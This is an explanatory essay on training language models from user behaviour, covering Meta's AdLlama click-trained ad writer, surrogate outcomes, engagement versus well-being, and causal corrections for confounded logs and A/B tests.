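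A second reward model can't catch an error that both models share. If people click on exaggerated claims, both models will learn to reward exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare a small number of outputs. Although the method was designed to train on clicks, it still used human judgment. Contractors wrote some of the ads that the model first learned to imitate, and the researchers used human preferences to help decide when to stop training.

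### Ten weeks on Facebook

The live test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly assigned 17,217 of them to AdLlama and 17,632 to the second imitation model. Both groups used the same interface, and their earlier CTRs, account ages and budgets were similar.

The researchers added up each advertiser's results over the ten weeks. They counted only new direct-response ads shown in Facebook's mobile feed. Direct-response ads ask the viewer to do something, such as buy, sign up or donate.

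| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% | 0.0296 |
| CTR, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% | 0.0046 |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% | below 0.01 |

The headline 6.7% increase in CTR comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget, experience and several other characteristics. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test is fairly good evidence that AdLlama raised CTR, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Other regression models gave nearly the same estimate.

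The unadjusted gap is about twice as large. It compares the groups by total clicks divided by total impressions, so an advertiser with a million impressions counts a thousand times as much as one with a thousand. A few large advertisers whose ads were already doing well could therefore raise one group's figure, even if the groups look alike when every advertiser counts equally. That may be why the adjustment halves the gap. The researchers were right to lead with the smaller number.

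In a separate analysis of clicks and impressions, clicks per advertiser rose (p = 0.0023) and impressions did not detectably change. So the CTR did not rise only because Meta showed the ads fewer times.

Advertisers with AdLlama created about as many ads as the others but used more versions of the text. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers were happier with the suggestions. That is plausible, since advertisers were free to ignore them, but the researchers did not ask advertisers whether they were happier.

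### How much of the gain is better writing?

Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, called the results "convincing", and they are convincing about clicks. The test measured what the reward model had learned to predict, but it was still informative because a learned reward can rise with no real improvement, as it did with eBay's star ratings. AdLlama's learned reward rose during training, and actual clicks on Facebook then rose too.

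However, the gain could come from the number of texts rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama gave the delivery system more texts per ad, and the system favors whichever performs best. With more texts to choose from, it can find a better one even if the average text is no better. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for developers also says that adding text options can help performance, partly by making ads less repetitive.

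The size of this effect depends on how much the texts' CTRs differ. Suppose their true CTRs follow a bell curve with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the delivery system always finds the best text. The best of three texts will average 3.25% and the best of four 3.31%, a relative gain of just under 2%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain is nearly 5%. AdLlama's advertisers had 18.5% more texts, a smaller increase than going from three to four. On these assumptions, the extra texts could explain part of the 6.7% but probably not all of it. The paper doesn't report how much the CTRs of an ad's texts differ, so it's uncertain how much of the 6.7% they explain.

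In the email experiment by Lee and colleagues, much of the AI model's advantage over people came from having many attempts and a live test that could find the best of them. People wrote 10 versions and the model wrote 40. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and AI versions took the top six places. But with 40 of the 50 entries, AI versions would have taken all six places by luck alone about one time in four. Only 22 versions beat the average human one, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the AI versions did. In two further experiments, the best AI version won by 46.7% and 36.2%, and AI versions outnumbered human ones by more than three to one in both.

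A gain is equally useful to an advertiser whether it comes from better writing or from having more texts to choose from. The source matters for judging RLPF, though, because any model that offers advertisers more versions they are willing to use could produce a gain without writing better. The paper doesn't report a cleaner test, such as giving both groups the same number of texts per ad, or showing texts from the two models at random and comparing them one to one.

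The choice of baseline also limits the conclusion. AdLlama and the imitation model have the same starting point, so comparing them isolates the effect of the extra training, which the researchers wanted to measure. But every advertiser in the test had an AI tool, so the test can't show whether AdLlama's ads beat ads written entirely by people. It also can't show whether a stronger model than Llama 2, which dates from 2023 and was small even then, would have done as well with good instructions and no training on clicks.

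Meta also trained AdLlama in only one round, on old data. The reward model had learned from ads written by people but had to score ads written by AdLlama, so it could fail as the fixed reward model for Pong had. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training, which would also let the model try styles that no advertiser had used and keep up with trends.

The researchers also point out that the reward ignores whether a text appeals to the advertiser, who has to accept it before any Facebook user can see it. Suppose one suggestion would get a CTR of 4% but advertisers accept it only 10% of the time, and another would get 3.5% and they accept it 30% of the time. AdLlama's training favors the first. The researchers propose multiplying the predicted CTR by the chance that an advertiser selects the text, which would give the first suggestion a score of 0.4%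 and the second 1.05%.

### Purchases and readers

The paper reports outcomes for clicks, impressions, ads and text variations, but not purchases. It describes the higher CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That goes beyond the evidence, because return on investment depends on what the ads cost and what they bring in, and the test measured neither.

The missing figure could easily matter. If AdLlama's ads attracted more casual clicks, and the share of clickers who bought something fell by 6.3%, the 6.7% gain in clicks would produce no extra sales. Clearer ads could instead have brought in better customers and raised sales by more than clicks. The difference would matter a lot to an advertiser who pays for each click.

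The paper also doesn't report how the ads affected the people who saw them. It doesn't give the rate of false claims in AdLlama's texts, even though the researchers had noticed invented facts in the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models. Advertisers are supposed to catch such errors when they select a text, but they also benefit from text that oversells. The paper has no figures on how many people hid or reported the ads, or felt misled after clicking. The researchers mention that variety among ads matters for users' experience, but leave it to future work. If thousands of advertisers take suggestions from one model trained toward one target, their ads may well start to sound alike.

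Later projects have started to reward more than clicks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, train an ad writer on predicted conversion rates together with criteria for quality and diversity. Lee and colleagues still report only engagement, because conversions are noisier and take longer to arrive. Barro, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs*, train on purchases and have their system also set the price, but the buyers are simulated. Expected revenue rose by 5% to 6% in three of their four simulations and by 56% in the other. All of the 56% gain came from the model learning to include more often the one ad feature that the researchers had programmed the buyers to reward.

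## Choosing the outcome that stands for the goal

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases were too rare to show which of two ad texts was better. Other companies that train on user behavior also use a proxy they can count, because they can't observe what they want, such as sales, loyal customers or satisfied users, for each output.

A useful proxy has to occur often enough to separate two outputs, and soon enough for developers to train on it. The output must be able to change it. It must also be tied to the intended goal, so that outputs that raise it tend to serve the goal. The common choices all fall short somewhere:

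| Outcome | How often | How soon | Effect of one output | Tie to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | A few per 100 views | Seconds | Large | Loose |
| Thumbs-up on an answer | When a user bothers | Seconds | Large | Loose, since the user may not know yet if the answer worked |
| Purchase | A few per 1,000 views, or fewer | Hours to weeks | Small next to price and product | Close, for the seller |
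| Still a user next month | Once per user | A month | Tiny | Close, for the company |
| Well-being | Only when someone asks | Weeks to years | Tiny | Close, for the user |

A plentiful signal can mislead. In an invented example, a shop tests new ad text against the old text and shows each version 10,000 times.

| | Old text | New text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 3.1% | 3.3% | |
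| Clicks | 310 | 330 | +6% |
| Purchases per click | 5% | 4.5% | |
| Expected purchases | 15.5 | 14.9 | −4% |

The new text brings more clicks and fewer sales, perhaps because it attracts people who are curious but don't want the product. A preference pair based on clicks would probably mark it as the better text. Basing the pair on purchases would hardly help, because the number of purchases per 10,000 impressions varies by chance by about four in either direction, and the real difference is less than one.

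A rule of thumb for A/B tests gives the number of impressions each text needs:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the rate, and d is the difference that the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting. n is about 124,000 for the rise in clicks and about 5.7 million for the fall in purchases, so the shop would know that the new text gets more clicks long before it could learn that the text loses sales.

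An outcome can also be frequent and valuable but depend very little on the output. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) discusses companies that predict which customers are about to leave and offer those customers a discount. The company needs to know whose decision the discount would change, and some customers at high risk will leave whatever it offers. The paper also points out that a proxy can get the size of an effect wrong and still lead to the right action. That suits preference pairs, which record only a winner, but in the shop's case judging by clicks gives the wrong winner.

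### When a short-term outcome can stand in

Medical researchers call a stand-in of this kind a *surrogate outcome*. A cancer trial may measure tumor size, for example, because survival takes years to observe. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out what has to be true for a surrogate to work. They consider a researcher who has data from an experiment that recorded only short-term outcomes, and older records that contain both those outcomes and the long-term one.

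Predicting the long-term outcome from short-term ones requires three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, after adjusting for known characteristics, chance decided who got which version, as in an A/B test. *Surrogacy* means that the version affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, so knowing which version someone got adds nothing to the prediction once their short-term outcomes and background are known. *Comparability* means that the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one equally well in both sets of data.

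Clicks fail the surrogacy condition in the shop's example. The condition requires people who clicked on the new text to buy as often as people who clicked on the old one, but they buy 4.5% of the time instead of 5%. The shop can check this because it knows which text each buyer saw. Athey and colleagues note that a researcher can't test the condition without a dataset that contains both the version each person saw and their long-term outcome.

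Their remedy is to combine several short-term outcomes into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome that the older records predict for a person:

index(s, x) = average long-term outcome among people with short-term outcomes s and background x

The estimated effect of the new version is the average index of the people who got it minus the average of those who didn't.

Suppose the shop also records whether a visitor stays on its site for at least a minute. In its older records, a fifth of visitors stayed, and 21% of those bought something, compared with 1% of the rest. That gives the usual 5% overall. With clicks alone, the shop would predict 330 × 5%, or 16.5 purchases from the new text. But only 17.5% of the new text's visitors stay for a minute, so the index gives:

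330 × (0.175 × 21% + 0.825 × 1%) = 14.9 purchases

Athey and colleagues discuss a clickbait ad that raises clicks without raising interest in the item. They argue that measuring time on the website as well as clicks would reduce the error in estimating the ad's effect. This wouldn't always remove the error. For example, if the ad promised a free gift that didn't exist, visitors might spend several minutes looking for it and then leave.

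Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program in California whose effects researchers had followed for nine years. They estimated the program's long-term effect on employment in one county using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. Their estimate came close to the one based on all nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller. It is more precise because the index leaves out variation in later employment that is unrelated to the program. But its margin of error doesn't include the risk that the index's assumptions are false.

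*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training a model, since it uses predicted long-term revenue to learn a policy for choosing which customers to target. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. By contrast, estimates of the intervention's effect from a surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months.

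### The surrogate paradox

People with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced those heartbeats, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate (here, the irregular heartbeats) that is associated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse.

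One cause is a direct harm that outweighs the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a cancer treatment whose risk of lethal toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit measured by the surrogate, so patients may improve on the surrogate without living longer. An exaggerated ad could work the same way if bolder claims won more clicks but also put off more of the people who reached the shop.

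Confounding can also produce the paradox. People who already want a product tend both to click on its ads and to buy it, so clicks and purchases are correlated in past data. That correlation would exist even if clever wording brought in extra clicks that never led to a sale.

Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate for some people and worsen the outcome for others. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that greatly increases engagement among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among those who were very likely to. As a result, total engagement and cancellations both rise.

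A strong correlation between a proxy and the goal is weak evidence that the proxy is safe to train on. The developer needs to know whether *changing* the outputs moves the proxy and the goal in the same direction.

### How often the short run misleads

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

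Netflix examined 200 A/B tests, and in 95% of them a decision made at two weeks agreed with the one at two months. Agreement could be this high even with a poor metric if most tests led to no launch at either date. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) argues that shorter tests are worth the loss in reliability because they let Netflix run more of them.

Sigerson and colleagues report that elaborate indices often improve little on the short-run version of the metric a platform cares about, such as daily visits in the first week as a stand-in for daily visits in six months. The short-run metric works less well for rare events such as travel bookings. Indices built from ordinary user records can also mislead, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, statistical methods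 applied to such records sometimes got the sign of the long-term effect wrong. Building the index from experiments avoids this problem, but it requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many.

The known reversals are worrying for anyone training a model to write, because several of them involve content quality:

- Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures. After two years it was less active.
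- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their searches and gradually came back less often.

When a model is trained on clicks to write headlines or ads, reinforcement learning automatically searches for whatever raises the metric, while an ordinary product test tries one idea. One workshop participant described how such a search can make a proxy unreliable. Engagement on day 7 may predict engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but if a team raises the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, that relationship no longer holds. A proxy that has worked well in product decisions may therefore fail as a reward, because reinforcement learning tests it harder.

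Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence on long-run effects is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive. The long experiments companies do run may not be typical, since companies tend to end ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large. The researchers see no substitute for running some experiments for a long time.

### What people do and what they say they want

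Each of these comparisons is between two business metrics. A company could perfectly predict its users' activity six months ahead and still not know whether they were glad to have spent the time.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

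The tweets selected by the ranking were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, participants rated the ranking's selections only slightly higher overall (0.06) and its political selections lower (−0.18). Yet in Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it.

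The comparison is good because it holds fixed the accounts each person had chosen to follow. It can't show lasting effects, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The small positive rating overall also counts against the simple story that engagement ranking gives people what they dislike, and the clear conflict between the ranking and people's preferences was over politics.

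Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a greedy company. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, the reflective side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side still carries the user on to the next item with probability p each time. An item that the reflective side wants has an average value of v, and every item costs W, the value of doing something else. In the simplest case this gives:

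items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × items per session

With v at 1.5 and W at 1, some invented settings give these results:

| Platform | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More worthwhile content | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive content | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very compulsive content | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19, if the user visits | −4 |

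Session length rises from 11 to 14 whether the platform makes its content more worthwhile or more compulsive, so an A/B test on session length can't distinguish the two. If p reaches 0.9, the reflective side, which decides whether to visit at all, foresees a bad session and stays away, so engagement drops to zero after climbing steadily. The model assumes that the reflective side's wishes are what the person really wants, which someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might dispute.

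Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use small amounts of other data to learn which kind of content they have, and Facebook now does something like this. In January 2026 Meta described a survey in which randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests from behavior had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they identified as matches weren't. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2% and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

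Few viewers answer surveys, so the model predicts how everyone else would answer, using the main ranking system's predictions of behavior as inputs. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%, so the two goals didn't conflict here. But the survey question would not show whether someone had watched too many videos, even if each one matched their interests perfectly.

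### The case for behavior

Behavior has advantages over stated preference. Everyone who uses a product produces behavioral data, while only a few people answer surveys, and Meta had to reweight its survey answers to correct for this. People also act for their own purposes and with something at stake, even if it is only their time. On eBay, star ratings of translated titles were nearly useless, but the model learned something about translation from the words buyers typed into the search box.

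What people say they want isn't always better for them or for others, either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets for each participant by that person's own ratings. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The result might have been different with a larger pool of tweets.

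In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive side can prolong a session, but the reflective side decides whether to come back. Return visits should therefore be better evidence of what people want than session length is. Chai's results fit this, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. But retention takes a month to measure, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users don't leave until the platform has already become bad for them.

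### Promises about engagement and the case for well-being

AI companies have begun to say publicly what they will not optimize for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Under the heading "No other objectives", the Spec commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a student may gain a lot from a long session, but nobody can check the promise without a way to measure benefit. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

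Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that its model Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. This standard is close to the reflective side that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but it applies to Claude's conduct and doesn't specify which signals a developer should train on.

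In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers train and evaluate directly for long-term well-being. Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated over several weeks it may keep the person from facing the situation. Raters, or users clicking a thumbs-up button, won't penalize that effect if they judge one answer at a time.

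The proposal keeps ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarizing. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users could choose the assistant's role, such as a coach who challenges them, and overrule its advice. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and that follow-up surveys raise privacy problems and should be voluntary.

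The harder problem is getting enough data. A company could send users an existing questionnaire on life satisfaction weeks after a conversation. But suppose a new way of answering personal questions raised scores by 0.02 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, the company would need 16/0.02², or 40,000, completed questionnaires for each version. A large company could collect that many to compare two models, but not to compare two answers to a single prompt, as a preference pair requires.

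Anderson and colleagues suggest signals that are easier to collect. Raters could score single answers for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view, once researchers had checked that these habits predict later outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use the prediction as a reward. That prediction would be a surrogate index for conversations and would depend on the same assumptions. In particular, the link between early signs and later well-being would have to hold for conversations that the new policy produces, so the company would need to keep collecting follow-up answers as the policy changed.

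## Collecting comparisons that show what the text caused

A company can choose a sensible outcome to measure and still train its model on unfair comparisons. Raters compare two answers side by side, but a business log usually records one text, the people who saw it and what they did next. If one text in the log did better than another, the reason may be its audience or timing.

Loghmani gives the example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. In past data, titles containing "affordable" may go with more reservations simply because cheap places get more reservations. Price is then a *confounder*, because it affects both the words in the title and how well the listing does. Some invented figures show how large the error can be:

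| | Titles with "affordable" | Titles without it |
|---|---|---|
| Views of cheap listings | 900 | 200 |
| Booking rate, cheap listings | 10% | 10% |
| Views of expensive listings | 100 | 800 |
| Booking rate, expensive listings | 4% | 4% |
| Booking rate, all listings | 9.4% | 5.2% |

The word makes no difference at either price, yet overall, titles that contain it get almost twice as many bookings per view. A model trained on the overall rates would learn to use the word everywhere, even for a luxury riverside house.

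*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) explains when a difference in outcomes can be credited to the text. It assumes that each person has a response to every possible text, although researchers observe only the response to the text that person saw. If the way people were assigned texts is unrelated to those responses, the average response among the people who saw a text estimates the average response if everyone had seen it.

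Random assignment meets this condition. Without it, a company has to compare cases that are alike in everything that affected both the text and the response, such as listings at the same price. Raters' comparisons can also be confounded. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) includes differences between individual users among the confounders of ordinary preference data.

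### Randomized tests

The best evidence comes from tests that assign texts to people at random. Much of the public research uses tests by Upworthy, a US publisher that tried out several headlines or images for each article. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes the archive of these tests, which holds 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million impressions. Within a test, each version had the same chance of appearing. In one test, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions. A headline that presented Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking in New York got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, more than twice the rate.

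Randomization can fail without anyone noticing. The Upworthy Research Archive team (2024) rechecked tests that seemed at risk of a sample ratio mismatch, in which versions that should get equal traffic don't. They found a pattern suggesting a technical fault from June 2013 to January 2014, which may have affected 22% of the tests. According to *About the Archive*, the problem did not materially change the findings of six published studies, but the team advises against using tests from those months to confirm a hypothesis. The experiments by Loghmani and by Ye and colleagues both use headline tests from the whole period.

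### When an algorithm chooses the audience

Advertising platforms also offer A/B tests, but these randomize only which of two ads each user is eligible to see. The platform's delivery algorithm then shows each ad to the eligible users most likely to respond to it. The two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, a pattern known as *divergent delivery*.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed this in a Facebook test of job ads for the City of Detroit. The test reached 96,150 people, and every ad had the same target audience. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground. The difference is small, and an advertiser could correct for gender. But the algorithm also uses information that the platform doesn't share,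 so nobody outside it can correct for that.

Braun and Schwartz show with an invented example that divergent delivery can make the worse ad look better. An audience contains "Poets" and "Quants", and ad A uses words while ad B uses numbers. The figures are each ad's lift, meaning the extra response it causes:

| | Ad A (words) | Ad B (numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
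| Quants' share of the people who saw it | 42% | 74% |
| Reported lift | 20 | 24 |

Ad A works better on both groups, but ad B wins the test because the algorithm showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. A preference pair built from this test would teach a reward model to prefer the weaker text.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, which has four Meta employees among its five authors, defends divergent delivery as intentional. It argues that the tests measure what advertisers want to know, which is how an ad will do with the platform's targeting. This is a fair defense of the tests as forecasts, but it doesn't make them good training data for a writer. In the example above, showing ad A to ad B's audience would have produced a lift of 26 instead of 24.

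The same paper measured the problem in 181,890 A/B tests. The researchers compared the two audiences in each test on characteristics such as age, activity on the platform and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a user for ad targeting. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Many of the tests also varied the budget or target audience, which explains part of the imbalance. Among tests that held both fixed, 14.4% of the comparisons still exceeded 0.2 when the advertiser wanted conversions, and 5.1% did when the advertiser only wanted people to notice the ad.

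The imbalance disappeared in tests with the strictest setup, in which the ads had identical settings, the algorithm aimed to reach as many people as possible, and each person saw an ad about once. But only three tests in the sample had this setup. The researchers found 17 more by searching two further years of data, and one of the researchers had run another. So a platform could probably collect fair comparisons by running tests for that purpose, but it will find very few among its advertisers' past tests. Divergent delivery may also have affected the pairs that trained AdLlama. A company that sends emails can avoid the problem because it decides who gets each subject line.

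### Clicks on ranked lists

In a ranked list, a person may see both texts but look more closely at one because of its position. To account for this *position bias*, Joachims took a click to mean only that the user preferred that result to the ones they had skipped. Another approach keeps all the clicks but gives more weight to those in positions where people seldom look.

It starts by splitting the chance of a click in two:

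P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(click, if the user looks)

Suppose a news site shows headline A at the top of its page 1,000 times and gets 80 clicks, and shows headline B in fifth place 1,000 times and gets 30. A's click-through rate is more than twice B's. But if 80% of visitors look at the top position and only 20% look at the fifth, the estimates change:

A: 80 / 0.8 = 100 clicks per 1,000 visitors who look

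B: 30 / 0.2 = 150 clicks per 1,000 visitors who look

This is *inverse-propensity weighting*. The propensity is the chance of an observation occurring, here the chance that the user looked, and each click counts for one divided by that chance. If the propensities are right, B is the more attractive headline. The site can estimate the propensities by randomly swapping headlines between positions for a small share of visitors and measuring how many clicks the same headline gains or loses.

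The correction makes the estimate noisier because each of B's clicks now counts five times, so a few lucky clicks can change it a lot. The corrected gap between A and B is 50 clicks with a standard error of about 29, so the site would need more data to be confident that B is better. If nobody ever looked at a position, no weight could recover what people would have thought of the headline there.

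### What a model learns from plain logs

Ordinary logs are the easiest data to collect, but they provide the weakest evidence of what the text caused. Loghmani tested how easily a model picks up a confounder from such logs, using answers from Academia Stack Exchange, where people vote on answers to questions about university life. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher on average than those posted on Fridays. Questions posted on Mondays scored higher too, and question scores were correlated with views, so the Monday scores were probably higher because more people visit early in the week.

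Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. The phrase can't have caused any of the votes, because they were cast before it was added. A small language model first learned to imitate the answers, then trained with DPO on pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

| Model | Outputs with "Happy" | Outputs with "Monday" |
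|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After imitation | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The rise to 13.7% came from ordinary imitation, since about one answer in seven was from a Monday. The further rise to 21.2% came from the preference pairs, which compared answers to the same question that could come from different days.

Of the 1,845 pairs with exactly one Monday answer, the Monday answer won 958, or 52%, a lead small enough to be chance. But Loghmani set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.1, and at that setting preference training can turn a slight bias in the log into a much larger one in the model. If the answers were otherwise alike, the best policy under DPO's objective would multiply the odds of the phrase by (958/887)^(1/0.1), or about 2.2. That would raise its rate from 13.7% to about 26%, close to what happened.

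Logs still contain useful information. Loghmani used the Upworthy archive to compare a model trained on pairs from A/B tests with one trained on imitation logs, made by keeping only one random headline from each test. Both models then ranked pairs of headlines from tests not used in training. The model trained on experiments reached an AUC of 0.82, and the one trained on logs reached 0.74. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

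The gap reflects more than the harm from confounding, because the log-trained model also saw only about a quarter as many headlines and learned to predict each headline's click-through rate instead of the winner of a pair. But real logs could be worse than these, because an editor would have chosen which headline to run, whereas Loghmani chose at random.

Held-out logs can't show whether a reward model has learned how the text affects clicks. Upworthy's click-through rates rose and fell from month to month, and the held-out logs contained the same swings, so a model that had learned the swings looked accurate on them. Loghmani penalized large weights to stop the model from learning accidental patterns. A penalty of 18,000 gave the lowest error on held-out logs, but the model ranked the experimental pairs best with a penalty of 50,000. A company needs at least some randomized comparisons to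 find out whether its reward model has learned the effect of the text.

### Removing a known confounder

Loghmani's correction method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounders + noise

It estimates the second term, subtracts that estimate from each recorded outcome and trains the reward model on what remains. For rental titles, it would estimate how much price alone changes the booking rate and subtract that amount before scoring the wording.

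Loghmani estimated the confounder's effect using an *instrumental variable*, which affects the outcome only by shifting the confounder. Comparing popular and unpopular stories directly, for example, would mix the effect of popularity with the effect of the headlines that popular stories tend to have.

The tests of DeconfoundLM were simulations with sports headlines. Each headline's artificial score was its sentiment (how positive it sounded) plus a tenth of the popularity of its subject, plus noise. The goal was to write positive headlines. In one version popularity had nothing to do with sentiment. In the other, gloomy news was more popular, which canceled out the benefit of sounding positive. The table gives the average sentiment of the headlines that each model wrote:

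| Training | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Gloomy news more popular |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reward from the raw score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward from true sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The model trained on the raw score also learned to mention popular teams. In the first version, it named East Coast teams in 1,190 of 3,000 headlines, about twice as often as the imitation model. Giving the reward model the popularity figure was enough when popularity and sentiment were unrelated, but it hardly helped when they were entangled. In a later version of the paper, Loghmani reports that DeconfoundLM also beat ODIN by more than 16% in the entangled case. ODIN is a method that separates known confounders, such as length, from the reward.

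Loghmani built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions, so these results show only that the method works when those assumptions hold. The company must have recorded the confounder, the effects must be additive, and the remaining noise must be unrelated to the text. With real data, a company can seldom be sure of all three. Loghmani didn't try to correct the Upworthy data, because a monthly change in click-through rates might reflect new editors who wrote better headlines, and subtracting it would then remove part of what the model should learn. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, by Le, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes a correction to DPO for confounders such as topic and style, but any such method still has to separate the text's effect from everything that accompanied it.

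### Combining a small experiment with a large log

Lin and colleagues offer a way to use confounded data without relying on it completely. They start from a dataset in which people read and rated randomly assigned texts, and ask how well a new policy's texts would do. Inverse-propensity weighting gives an estimate:

estimated value = average of w × rating, where w = P(text under the new policy) / P(text in the experiment)

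Suppose the experiment showed texts A and B equally often, and they got average ratings of 60 and 40. A new policy would write A 80% of the time, so A's weight is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and B's is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The estimate is half of 1.6 × 60 plus half of 0.4 × 40, which comes to 56, the average rating a policy with an 80–20 split should get. Lin and colleagues train the policy to raise this estimate, a method they call causal preference optimization.

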